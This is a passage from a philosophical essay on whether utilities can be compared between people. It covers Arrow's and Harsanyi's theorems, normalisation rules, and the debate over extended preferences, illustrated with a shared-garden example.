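Ann and Bob share a garden and have to agree on one thing to put in it: apple trees (A), a barbecue (B) or a carp pond (C). Ann prefers A to B and B to C. Bob prefers B to C and C to A. Any numbers in the right order represent these rankings. Ann's could be 3, 2 and 1 or 1,000, 2 and 1, because the gaps between the numbers have no meaning.

Preferences over gambles give meaning to the gaps between utilities. Suppose Ann can choose between the barbecue (B) for certain and a lottery that gives her the apple trees (A) with probability p and otherwise the pond (C). She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and the barbecue if p is close to 0. Say she is indifferent when p is 0.3. If we set A at 1 and C at 0, B has to be 0.3, because the expected utility of the lottery is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0. Bob is indifferent between the pond and an even chance of the barbecue or the apple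 trees, so his numbers are B = 1, C = 0.5 and A = 0.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can do this for all options and lotteries at once if the person's ranking is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if someone prefers x to y and y to z, some lottery between x and z is better than y and another is worse. Independence requires that someone who prefers x to y also prefers a given chance of x to the same chance of y, when the rest of the lottery is the same.

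We chose 1 and 0 for convenience. If we had put Ann's apple trees at 10 and her pond at 4, the barbecue would have come out at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and these numbers would describe her choices just as well. In general, if the expected value of u represents a person's ranking of lotteries, so does the expected value of

u′ = au + b, where a is greater than 0,

and no other function will do. Squaring Ann's original numbers, for example, keeps the three plans in order but lowers the barbecue to 0.09. We would then wrongly predict that she would give up the barbecue for a 10% chance of apple trees.

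Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The constant b moves the zero point and a changes the size of the unit, but neither affects ratios of differences. On both of Ann's scales, the difference between barbecue and apple trees is 7/3 as large as the difference between pond and barbecue.

With temperature, though, we can calibrate two thermometers by putting both in the same ice water. Ann's and Bob's preferences contain nothing that could do the work of the ice water, and the sum depends on it:

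| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Ann's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the original numbers, the barbecue has the highest total. If we triple Ann's numbers, the apple trees do, although she ranks every plan and every lottery exactly as before. Any multiplier above 10/7 changes the result. Changing b makes no difference, since adding 5 to all of Bob's numbers adds 5 to every total. For a fixed group of people, addition therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero. Asking Ann and Bob about more lotteries wouldn't help us find that unit, because their numbers already fit every choice they would make.

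The pond ranks below the barbecue whatever units we use, because both of them prefer the barbecue. This follows from what economists call the Pareto principle, that x is better than y if everyone prefers x to y. The principle is hard to object to, but it rarely decides between options. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) point out that few policies benefit some people without harming others, and that rejecting every policy that harms someone amounts to a conservative defence of the status quo.

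### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps we could rank the plans collectively without adding anything. In 1951 Arrow asked whether some rule could turn individual rankings into a complete and transitive collective ranking while meeting four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, x comes above y in the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y (the "independence of irrelevant alternatives").
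- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

He proved that no rule meets all four if there are at least three options. Suppose Ann and Bob are joined by a neighbour, Cleo, who prefers the pond to the apple trees and the apple trees to the barbecue. If they decide each pair by majority vote, the pond beats the apple trees, the apple trees beat the barbecue and the barbecue beats the pond, so the collective ranking is circular. They could avoid the circle by giving each plan two points for a first place and one for a second. All three plans would then tie on three points. But if Cleo moved the pond down to second place, the apple trees would beat the barbecue by four points to three, which violates independence because nobody had changed their mind about those two.

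Knowing how people rank lotteries does not help, as Sen showed in 1970. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, sets out which further information does. His test is whether a comparison stays the same under every rescaling that fits the evidence. Ann's gain from A over B is 0.7 of Bob's loss on one pair of scales and 2.1 times his loss on another, so if preferences are all we have, that comparison is meaningless. If we could somehow rule out enough of the rescalings, some rules would become available:

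| What we can compare between people | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and we know only rankings of options | No | |
| Nothing, but we also know rankings of lotteries | No | |
| Levels: is Ann in A better off than Bob in B? | Yes | Rank options by how well off the worst-off person is |
| Units: does Ann gain more from A than Bob loses? | Yes | Rank options by the sum of utilities |
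| A zero line: is each person above or below a line that means the same for everyone? | Yes | Rank options by the number of people above the line, and let Ann break ties |

Different rules require different comparisons. On the original numbers, the barbecue is the best plan for whoever is worst off, because the lowest number is 0.3 with the barbecue and 0 with either other plan. If we add 5 to all of Bob's numbers, Ann becomes the worst-off person under every plan, and the apple trees are best. This change raises every plan's sum by 5, so the ranking by sum stays the same, but a rule about the worst off depends on whether Ann or Bob is worse off under each plan.

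Among the kinds of information List considers, a rule that meets Arrow's conditions exists exactly when at least one of these comparisons is meaningful. The conditions are weak, because even the rule in the last row of the table meets them, and hardly anyone would want Ann to break all the ties. So a comparison between people makes collective rules possible without making any particular one attractive, and utilitarians still need a reason to choose the sum.

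### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi offered one in 1955. He started from the other end, with a ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall, and asked what form such a ranking must take. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the assumptions of his aggregation theorem:

- The ranking of lotteries as better or worse for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
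- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi himself thought of the rankings as preferences, which comes to the same thing if welfare is preference satisfaction. None of the assumptions mentions addition. It nevertheless follows that the overall ranking goes by the expected value of a sum,

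W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the u's are the individuals' utility functions and the w's are positive weights.

To see why, consider two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. They are equally good for everyone and therefore equally good overall, so W depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Suppose we toss a fair coin to decide between the apple trees and the barbecue. Each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two plans. W is also halfway between its values for the two plans, because the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory too. The same reasoning applies to any other odds. If W rose faster at some levels of Ann's utility than at others, this would fail for some lottery, so her utility must contribute to W at a constant rate, which is her weight.

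The theorem doesn't determine the rates. One overall ranking could go by Ann's utility plus Bob's, and another by three times Ann's plus Bob's. Both satisfy all the assumptions, but the barbecue is best on one and the apple trees on the other. If someone judges the two plans equally good, we can infer that they give Ann's numbers a weight of 10/7, but they have to make the judgement before we can infer anything. Greaves accepts that, at most, Harsanyi established a weighted form of utilitarianism. (Harsanyi hoped to compare people by means of preferences about being one person rather than another.)

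Sen and the economist John Weymark had a different objection, which applies even within one life. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's numbers come from rankings of gambles. Bob's pond has the number 0.5 because he is indifferent between it and an even chance of the other two plans. He may just be cautious, though. Perhaps, in terms of how well his life goes, the pond is only 0.4 of the way from apple trees to barbecue, and he accepts the difference to avoid the risk. The sum would then contain 0.5 where a utilitarian would want 0.4. If everyone were cautious in this way, maximising the sum would favour gains to the badly off over equal gains to the well off, which is prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism. Harsanyi's numbers would measure welfare if people gambled so as to maximise their expected well-being, but expected utility theory does not include that assumption.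 *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Sevilla 2009) uses Broome's name for it, "Bernoulli's hypothesis".

Harsanyi wasn't persuaded. He thought it would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation" to evaluate policies with these numbers while refusing to call them measures of welfare. Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point, but that there was a good reason to miss it. Her example is a team moving cubic packages through doorways of various sizes. Someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means sides twice as long, but not if it means twice the volume. Everyone on the team can tell which of two packages is bigger, but the way people use the words doesn't settle what counts as twice as big.

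Greaves argues that "well-being" was probably vague in a similar way before the 1940s. People largely agreed on which lives were better for someone, but they had not fixed a scale for how much better. Harsanyi made the term precise by tying it to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, much as a physicist might stipulate that "mass" means rest mass. Other scales are conceivable. If hedonism is true, we might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measure whatever in the brain underlies happiness. But we would have no particular reason to expect such a scale to match how much a change matters to a person, whereas a scale based on rankings of lotteries has at least some connection with that.

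This seems a fair defence of Harsanyi's use of the word, although it makes his conclusion less impressive. If "well-being" was vague, someone who makes it precise in another way can reject the sum of Harsanyi's utilities without misunderstanding anything. Greaves also confines her defence to the scale within each life, so even if 0.5 perfectly measures how good the pond is for Bob, we still don't know whether to triple Ann's numbers.

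### The zero–one rule

A simple way to supply the missing unit is to assign 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. The original numbers for Ann and Bob already follow this zero–one rule, and on those numbers the barbecue won. The rule seems fair because nobody's preferences can span a wider range than anyone else's.

Now somebody suggests a dog run (D). Ann quite likes the idea and puts it at 0.5. Bob is terrified of dogs and ranks it far below everything else, at −4 on his old scale. To fit his preferences between 0 and 1 we have to squeeze the other three plans together near the top:

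| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The apple trees now win, although the dog run comes last and neither person has changed their mind about the other plans or any lottery over them. Bob's preference for the barbecue over the apple trees counts for a fifth of what it did, because he is afraid of dogs. If A and B had been the only plans, Ann and Bob would each have given 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, and the plans would have tied. Adding the pond breaks the tie in favour of the barbecue, and then adding the dog run makes the apple trees win, even though nobody was ever going to build the pond or the dog run.

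The rule therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, and people could exploit this. Ann has a reason to propose a dog run just to get her apple trees. Bob has a reason to lie about his fear. If he claimed to mind the dog run no more than the apple trees, both options would get 0 on his scale and the barbecue would win again. According to Armstrong in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that respects the Pareto principle violates independence and is vulnerable to lying, unless one party dictates the outcome.

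We could instead apply the rule to everything Bob is able to rank, including options that aren't available. Then suggesting a dog run would change nothing, since his scale would already include his horror of dogs. But his influence over the garden would depend on how bad a fate he could imagine. If he read a story about something worse than he had ever considered, his preferences about the garden would count for less, and he might lose the barbecue. And if he could always imagine a much worse fate, without limit, his scale would have no bottom to set at 0.

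### Is the preference theorist stuck with it?

Hausman argued in 1995, in the journal Mind, that anyone who identifies welfare with preference satisfaction has to accept the zero–one rule all the same. Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, summarises his argument in three premises:

1. The only way to compare the preferences of different people is the zero–one rule.
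2. The zero–one rule is unfair.
3. A conception of well-being is untenable if it does not permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

If all three are true, well-being is not preference satisfaction.

Hausman bases his claim that no other rule is available on the preference-satisfaction theory itself, not on fairness. If being well off is just having one's preferences satisfied, everyone who has their most preferred life is as well off as the theory allows. To say that Ann at the top of her ranking is better off than Bob at the top of his, we would need some other measure, such as happiness, which the theory counts only as something people may prefer. The same reasoning applies to the bottom of each ranking. If the rankings have a top and a bottom, then once both are fixed, people's rankings of lotteries determine everything in between.

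To show how odd the results can be, Sevilla imagines two men, each living the life he would choose over all others. John is depressed and the other man is happy. A theory that uses only choices has to rate them as equally well off and treat John's depression as irrelevant. Denying that a depressing life could really be John's first choice requires assuming that choices and moods go together. We could only find that out by comparing people's states of mind, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

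Weintraub finds Hausman's arguments for the zero–one rule unsuccessful. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, also argue that it isn't the only possibility, since many other formulas would put people's utilities on one scale. Sen had suggested one that gives everyone's worst option 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1. But the existence of other formulas doesn't by itself refute Hausman. He can reply that under Sen's formula two people at the top of their rankings usually get different numbers, and that no difference in how fully their preferences are satisfied explains why.

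A more promising approach is to question whether the degree to which a person's preferences are satisfied depends only on where the outcome falls in their ranking. This was premise 5a in the empty-content argument, and Hausman needs it as much as the critic of adding does. If preferences also differ in strength, Paul the artist might get more satisfaction than Rob the banker when each has his first choice. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, offers a related solution. He agrees that comparing the satisfaction of different people's preferences raises a serious conceptual problem, and he finds none of the existing solutions satisfactory. But he argues that the problem does not arise for desires, and that we can make at least a limited range of objective comparisons between how well people's desires are satisfied. Anyone who follows him replaces preference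 satisfaction with a different theory of welfare, which is roughly what Hausman wanted.

Weintraub's other objection is that if Hausman is right about which conceptions of well-being are untenable, we can use the same test against other plausible conceptions of the good, such as hedonism. Sevilla remarks that he can't tell whether he is happier than the man who has just walked past his table. How serious this is for Hausman depends on what it takes for a theory to "permit" comparisons. If the theory must give us a workable way of making them, hedonism struggles too. If it must only leave room for a correct answer, hedonism passes, since there may well be a fact about which of the two men is happier. Hausman's complaint about the zero–one rule is that its answers, though often easy to calculate, are wrong, which is a different problem from a hedonist's being unable to find out the answer.

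### Giving everyone an equal say

If the zero–one rule is optional, another formula may do better. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is the same for everyone. Unlike the zero–one rule, which uses only each person's best and worst options, this method uses all of them.

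They apply the idea to moral theories as well as to people, because someone who is unsure which moral theory is true also has to compare scales that lack a common unit. One of their examples is meant to show the problem with looking only at the extremes. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should let her family die. Equalising the variances reduces the absolutist theory's influence, since a theory that puts every option at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range. It would likewise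 reduce the influence of a neighbour who regarded every plan for the garden as either perfect or unbearable.

Their more formal argument is geometrical. With n options, a person's utilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options is on the line where every coordinate is equal, and has no effect on which option gets the highest sum. The further a point is from that line, the more influence the person has, so giving everyone an equal say means putting everyone at the same distance from it. If distance is measured in the ordinary way, this equalises variances. Measuring it by the largest difference in any one coordinate equalises ranges instead, as the zero–one rule does, and measuring it by the sum of the differences leads to a third rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the ordinary measure is not obviously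 correct here.

They also support equalising variances with an analogy to voting. Suppose we give a little extra weight to one party's preferences without knowing what the others want. We must equalise variances for the expected benefit to that party, by its own lights, to be the same whichever party we choose. If we consider only the chance of changing the result, and not how much the change matters to the party, we get a different rule. They tentatively favour equalising variances because it is the only rule that both arguments can support.

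Adding the dog run as an option still works to Bob's disadvantage under variance normalisation. With the three original plans, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.42 for Ann's numbers and 0.41 for Bob's. Dividing by these hardly changes the relative size of their numbers, and the barbecue wins. If we include the dog run and give all four plans equal weight, then in the new units Ann gains 1.9 from having apple trees instead of the barbecue, and Bob loses only 0.5. The apple trees therefore win, as they did under the zero–one rule.

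Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would apply the rule to all the decisions that might arise, weighted by a prior probability of facing them, rather than to a single menu. They show that using a single menu can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in successive decisions, and that it prevents any decision from mattering more to one party than to another. Their approach helps Bob a little, because the barbecue wins again if the dog run has a weight of one in a thousand and the other plans share the rest equally. Under the zero–one rule, applied to his whole ranking, the apple trees would win however unlikely the dog run was. But the result now depends on the probabilities, and we must use the same probabilities for everyone we compare. Ann and Bob may disagree about how likely a dog run is, and their preferences do not settle whose estimate to use.

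It is also unclear what the normalised sum measures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list three possible purposes for normalisation: to report how utilities really compare, to adjust them for fairness even if they really compare differently, or to put them on one scale when there is no fact about how they compare. They leave open which is right, and disagree among themselves about whether an equal say has any bearing on real comparisons. If the purpose is fairness, the rule resembles one person, one vote. It may be an excellent way to settle a dispute about a garden, but counting votes does not measure how much the voters stand to gain. If Rob cared mildly about everything and Paul cared intensely, variance normalisation would remove that difference.

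### Unknown, or not there to be known

Someone might doubt that there was any difference to remove. List separates two things this could mean. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence is consistent with both it and a rival comparison. It is indeterminate if, in addition, there is no fact about which of them is correct. If comparisons between Ann and Bob are merely underdetermined, one of the two sums is right, but we can't tell which. If they are indeterminate, neither sum is right, and even knowing everything would not help us choose between them.

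List develops the point through an analogy with translation, borrowed from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist notices that speakers of an unfamiliar language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. They might mean "rabbit", but they might equally mean "undetached rabbit part" if the linguist adjusts other dictionary entries to fit. Quine held that no evidence could settle the matter and that there was no further fact to discover. We can still translate, because conventions and a preference for simplicity let us choose one scheme and stick to it. List thinks that interpersonal comparisons may work in the same way, and so may be possible even if they are indeterminate.

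He asks us to suppose that facial expressions, neural activity or the speed of people's choices always rose and fell with their utility, which would be far better evidence than we have. These signs would give us a common unit only if we also assumed that everyone shows utility in the same way. Without that assumption, we could multiply Ann's utilities by ten, say that she shows a tenth as much of what she feels, and still fit every observation. The economist William Stanley Jevons had this possibility in mind when he wrote that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind."

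List distinguishes three attitudes to the assumption. Some people think it is true, perhaps because they take utility to be a brain state. Others, including Harsanyi, accept it as good scientific method, because if two people are alike in every observable respect, it would be gratuitous to suppose that they differ in a hidden one. Sceptics reply that science gives us no reason to suppose anything either way. (Donald Davidson, whom List cites for this reply, had his own answer, based on what it takes to understand another person at all.) List thinks we may legitimately appeal to simplicity to choose between rival comparisons, so long as we admit that the evidence does not determine the choice.

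His argument is about utility as a state that people can experience only from the inside. Such a state could plausibly have an intensity that outsiders cannot discover. It is harder to suppose that preference satisfaction has a hidden intensity if a preference is only a ranking. We stipulated Ann's and Bob's rankings of every plan and lottery at the start, so on that view nothing about their preferences remains hidden. Unless Hausman is right that the zero–one rule follows from the theory, there is no common unit for us to discover.

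List's other way to choose between rival comparisons needs no evidence beyond rankings of lotteries. We pick two conditions we consider morally significant, such as severe deprivation and having plenty, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is worth the same to everyone, which fixes a common unit. Suppose that escaping deprivation is a step of 0.2 on Ann's original scale and 0.6 on Bob's. Making the steps equal means tripling Ann's numbers, so she gets her apple trees. The tripling is no longer arbitrary, but it rests on our judgement that deprivation is equally bad for both of them, which neither ranking contains.

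## The claim that everyone has the same extended preferences

Ann and Bob each ranked plans for the garden, but neither ranking compares Ann with Bob. Harsanyi thought this was because they had ranked only plans. People also have preferences about whom to be, and a ranking of whole lives, including the tastes that go with them, would compare one person with another. Harsanyi and Arrow both believed that everyone would rank such lives in the same way.

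### Being Makena or being Laurence

Greaves and Lederman explain the idea with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. These are ordinary preferences about what to eat, but each of them can also rank four "extended alternatives":

- being Makena, with Makena's preferences, and eating meat
- being Makena, with Makena's preferences, and eating fish
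- being Laurence, with Laurence's preferences, and eating meat
- being Laurence, with Laurence's preferences, and eating fish

Suppose that everyone, including Makena and Laurence, ranks being Makena with meat first, being Laurence with fish second, being Makena with fish third and being Laurence with meat last. Everyone would rather be Makena with the dish she likes than Laurence with the dish he likes, so a preference theorist could conclude that she is better off. The comparison needs no normalisation, because a single ranking covers both people's situations.

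A shared ranking of lotteries would supply unit comparisons too. Suppose Ann and Bob agree about the following gambles. In the first, the garden has apple trees (A), and the toss of a coin settles whether you live there as Ann, with her tastes, or as Bob, with his. In the second, the garden has a barbecue (B), and the coin settles the same thing. If u represents their shared ranking, they prefer the first gamble exactly when

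½u(A, Ann) + ½u(A, Bob) > ½u(B, Ann) + ½u(B, Bob),

which is true exactly when the apple trees have the higher sum. We can no longer triple Ann's numbers and leave Bob's alone, because the new numbers would misrepresent choices between being Ann and being Bob.

Harsanyi used a thought experiment like this to argue for utilitarianism. His impartial observer has an equal chance of being each member of society and takes on that person's "subjective attitudes and tastes" along with their circumstances. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that the argument leads to a single utilitarian formula only if all observers have the same extended preferences. Otherwise each observer adds up everyone's utilities on his or her own scale. Greaves and Lederman use the name "Principle of Full Coincidence" for the claim that all individuals have the same extended preferences.

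### Whether anyone can prefer to be someone else

"John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus" is good English, but it is harder to explain what John's preference is about. Harsanyi described making such comparisons as "imaginative empathy", in which you imagine yourself in another person's position, with that person's tastes, education and cultural values.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that there are attributes a person could not have had. In his example, Sue Dean, who was born in 1980, has to rank a possible life of Cleopatra, which ends in a Roman prison, against a possible life of Shakespeare, who writes great plays but struggles for money. Plausibly, nobody born in the first century BC could have been Sue. If so, Sue could not have been Mark Antony's lover or written *Hamlet*, and her preference to be Cleopatra is for something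 impossible. Telling her to ignore the attributes she cannot have may not help, because if a person's essential attributes include much of their mental history, the remaining lives might not be much like Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's.

Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two possible lives of Cleopatra, Sue asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra, which does not require her to be Cleopatra. The method does not extend to comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. In that case Sue just judges which of them is better off. Greaves and Lederman reply that this abandons the project of deriving welfare comparisons from preferences, because Sue's judgement is a belief about what preference theorists had to explain.

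Voorhoeve suggested instead that we consider someone with amnesia so severe that she has forgotten who she is, and ask whether she would rather learn that she is Makena, with a plate of meat on its way, or Laurence, with a plate of fish. Voorhoeve thinks that whether this approach works depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If that requires strongly similar preferences, the patient may be too unlike Laurence to turn out to be him. Adler worries that the patient lacks information about herself, such as whether her parents indoctrinated her, while the theory usually counts only informed preferences.

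Greaves and Lederman doubt that personal identity requires so much similarity, but they also think that nobody needs amnesia. Makena can prefer to recover from an illness while knowing that she will stay sick, even though she cannot coherently believe that she will recover. In the same way, she can prefer to be Laurence while knowing that she is Makena. Her preference is self-locating, which means that it ranks centred worlds, and the alternative with Laurence at the centre is an ordinary possible world in which nobody is both Makena and Laurence. Greaves and Lederman compare her to Lewis's example of Heimson, a madman who believes that he himself is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson is not Hume, so his delusion must have some other content, and whatever explains that content should also explain Makena's preference.

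Adler objects to the first-person version. If Sue knows who she is, he argues, "I am Cleopatra" can only be a fiction to her, and people's preferences about fictions are a poor guide to welfare. Sue might prefer, as a story, the life of an addict who dies in a street fight just after resolving to give up drugs to the life of a contented accountant. This is a good reason to be careful about what we ask Sue. But she could find the addict's story more gripping and still much prefer to be the accountant, and only her preference about whom to be is an extended preference.

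Even a coherent extended preference can fail to reflect who is better off. Adler imagines five people with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. A perfectly impartial spectator might not care whether she was the poorest or the richest, since the distribution would be the same either way, but the richest person is presumably better off. Preference theorists can respond much as they did to gifts to charity, by counting only self-interested preferences. With that restriction, extended preferences seem coherent enough to ask whether everyone has the same ones.

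### Putting the causes into the object

Harsanyi thought that everyone has the same extended preferences and that apparent disagreements come from incomplete descriptions of the alternatives. Suppose one person would rather have a life of adventure and a taste for adventure, and another would rather have a life of quiet contemplation and a taste for that. On Harsanyi's view, this difference has causes in their genes and upbringing, and psychological laws connect those causes with their preferences. If we add to the description of each life the causes that would produce the tastes that go with it, both people will rank the lives in the same way.

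Harsanyi sketched this argument in 1955 and developed it in 1977. The economist Jan Tinbergen independently gave a version in 1957, and Serge-Christophe Kolm gave another in 1972. "At bottom, all individuals have the same tastes, the same desires", Kolm wrote, in a translation by John Rawls from his essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982). If two people's preferences appear to differ, something makes the people different, and Kolm proposed to place this something "within the object of the preferences which we are considering". It then no longer helps to determine the structure of the preferences, so nothing is left to make them differ. Kolm called the result the "fundamental preference" of a society. If the society includes all human beings, he thought, this preference captures human nature.

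Arrow's version starts with wine. One person will pay a great deal for a good bottle, and another cannot taste the difference. Arrow proposed to count as goods "not only the wine but the ability to enjoy and discriminate". With a complete list of such goods, he thought, everyone should have the same utility function. In Rawls's presentation, it is

w = u(x, y),

where x describes a person's circumstances, such as possessions, rights and opportunities, and y describes the person, including abilities, skills and desires. The number w is the person's overall well-being. If u(x₁, y₁) is greater than u(x₂, y₂), then everybody, including the second person, would rather be the first.

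Arrow had been reluctant to compare people at all. In *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (Arrow 2014), a Spanish translation of a 1978 paper, he accepts statements such as "i in state x is better off than j in state y" because they are only ordinal, so we can interpret them as hypothetical choices. If we allow these comparisons and add some other conditions, including that all individuals count equally, only two rules for collective choice remain. One gives priority to the worst-off person and the other to the best-off. Even so, Arrow felt that to reduce someone to a list of qualities "is denying his individuality in a deep sense", though he was not sure he could defend the feeling.

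### Respecting the semicolon

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, is willing to grant that all preferences have causes and that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. His objection is to the step from there to a shared preference. He introduces it with someone who cares about comfort (c) and excitement (e), and who cares more about comfort with age (t):

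U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Age comes after a semicolon because it is a cause of the preferences and not one of the things ranked. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.89 at the age of 50 to 3.93 at 60 (using natural logarithms). This does not mean that you like getting older. If we divide the function by t/100, we get

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

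which ranks combinations of comfort and excitement exactly as U does at every age. But V falls from 7.78 to 6.55 over the same ten years. Neither change has anything to do with how you feel about your age, because the functions do not represent any preferences about age.

In general, if U(x; φ) represents preferences over objects x that depend on causes φ, then so does any function

V(x; φ) = f(U(x; φ), φ),

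as long as f increases in its first argument. We can stretch or shift the numbers differently for each value of φ without changing what anyone prefers. It follows that only comparisons between numbers with the same φ have any meaning.

Broome found the mistake of ignoring this in a paper on addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari, who took care to avoid it later. In a simplified version, a drinker's preferences tomorrow depend on

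w₁w₂ + b₂,

where w₁ is the whisky she drinks today, and w₂ and b₂ are the whisky and bread she consumes tomorrow. The more she drinks today, the more bread she would give up for whisky tomorrow. Yaari assumed that it is good for a person, other things equal, if her utility at any time goes up, and on this function drinking today raises tomorrow's utility. But if we divide by w₁, we get w₂ + b₂/w₁, which represents the same preferences tomorrow and goes down as she drinks more today.

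The mistake is easiest to make when a cause of preference is also an object of preference. Suppose that comfort itself is addictive, so that the weight you give it depends on how much you already have, which we can write as ĉ:

U(c, e; ĉ) = (ĉ/100) log c + (1 − ĉ/100) log e.

If you are living with 60 units of comfort, you prefer 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. If you are living with 40 units of comfort, you prefer the reverse. It is tempting to look for an overall ranking by judging each combination according to the preferences you would have if you lived with it. To do this, we replace ĉ with c:

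W(c, e) = (c/100) log c + (1 − c/100) log e.

But we could just as well have started by dividing U by ĉ/100, as we did with age, and then the merged function would be

W′(c, e) = log c + (100/c − 1) log e.

We could also have multiplied U by ĉ/100. All three starting points represent the same preferences at every level of comfort, but the merged functions conflict:

| Merged function | Comfort 60, excitement 40 | Comfort 40, excitement 60 |
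|---|---|---|
| From U (this is W) | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| From U divided by ĉ/100 (this is W′) | 6.55 | 9.83 |
| From U multiplied by ĉ/100 | 2.36 | 1.57 |

The two combinations are equally good according to the first function, the second combination is better according to W′, and the first combination is better according to the last function. We have no more reason to use one of these functions than another to measure how well off you are, and Broome concludes that we have no good reason to use any of them.

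The causal argument for full coincidence has the same structure. Let x now stand for a whole extended alternative, including conditions of life and personal characteristics, and let φ stand for everything that influences a person's extended preferences. The function U(x; φ) is the same for everyone, because anyone subject to the causes φ would have the same preferences. But it is universal only in the way that a tax schedule is when it applies to every taxpayer but they owe different amounts. U represents a different ordering of lives for each value of φ, and it does not single out one of these orderings as everybody's.

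Harsanyi may have missed this because extended alternatives are so detailed. Everything in φ also appears somewhere in x, so it can look redundant to list it twice. Broome replies that the values are different. The values in φ are the ones that shaped the person doing the ranking, and the values in x belong to the life that this person is thinking about. If we merge them, we get

W(x) = U(x; φ(x)),

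where φ(x) stands for the causes contained in the life x. This function takes the number for each life from the preferences of whoever would be living it, and it is as arbitrary as the merged functions for comfort and excitement.

### The academic and the financial adviser

Broome's own extended preferences provide a counterexample. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, even under the conditions British academics faced at the time. His reason is that an academic has a slight chance of making a worthwhile contribution to knowledge. He realises that he would not value knowledge as he does if he were a financial adviser, but he prefers his own life because he does value it. He expects a financial adviser, with her different values, to have the opposite preference.

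Now suppose we add the causes, as Kolm instructs. The academic compares being an academic, with an academic's tastes and the upbringing that led to them, with being an adviser who has an adviser's tastes and upbringing. He still prefers the first, because his actual upbringing gave him the values he uses to compare them. Kolm seems to have thought that people escape the influence of a cause by contemplating it as an object of preference, which Broome calls "a fantasy". Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome, and add that more information and more consistency would not obviously remove the disagreement, unless we count someone as irrational for valuing the wrong things.

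The merged function can even contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose both the academic and the adviser would rather be the adviser. We can represent the academic's preferences by assigning 5 to his life and 6 to hers, and the adviser's preferences by assigning 1 to his life and 2 to hers. The merged function takes the number for each life from the person who leads it, so the academic's life gets 5 and the adviser's gets 2. It therefore ranks his life above hers, though both prefer hers.

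The disagreement can arise even when people don't favour their own lives. In Mongin's adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker would each prefer the other's life. Both may understand exactly what the other's life and tastes are like.

Mongin also reads Harsanyi's argument differently. Harsanyi's detailed argument for uniformity is about amounts of utility, not preferences. He says that the utility a person would get from a given position depends on the position and on the causes that determine the person's preferences, and that the laws of psychology make this dependence the same for everybody. Mongin grants, for the sake of argument, that all observers who knew the laws would calculate the same amounts. But the conclusion that the adviser's life satisfies her preferences better than the academic's satisfies his is a prediction, and an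 observer can make it without preferring to be the adviser. If psychologists could calculate such amounts, we could compare people directly, without extended preferences.

Kolm did not accept Broome's criticism in a reply published in 1994. *The meaning of "fundamental preferences"* (Kolm 1995), which corrects the first sentence of that reply, describes fundamental preferences as "interpersonally comparable, ordinal and eudemonistic", where "eudemonistic" means that they concern happiness. Mongin reports that Kolm had always been interested in comparing people's well-being. On this reading, Kolm may be right that everyone's comparisons should agree, because "the shoemaker is happier than the banker" is true or false whoever says it. But the agreement then comes from a view about what well-being is, and a preference theorist cannot use it to derive comparisons of well-being from preferences.

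### If I had all your traits

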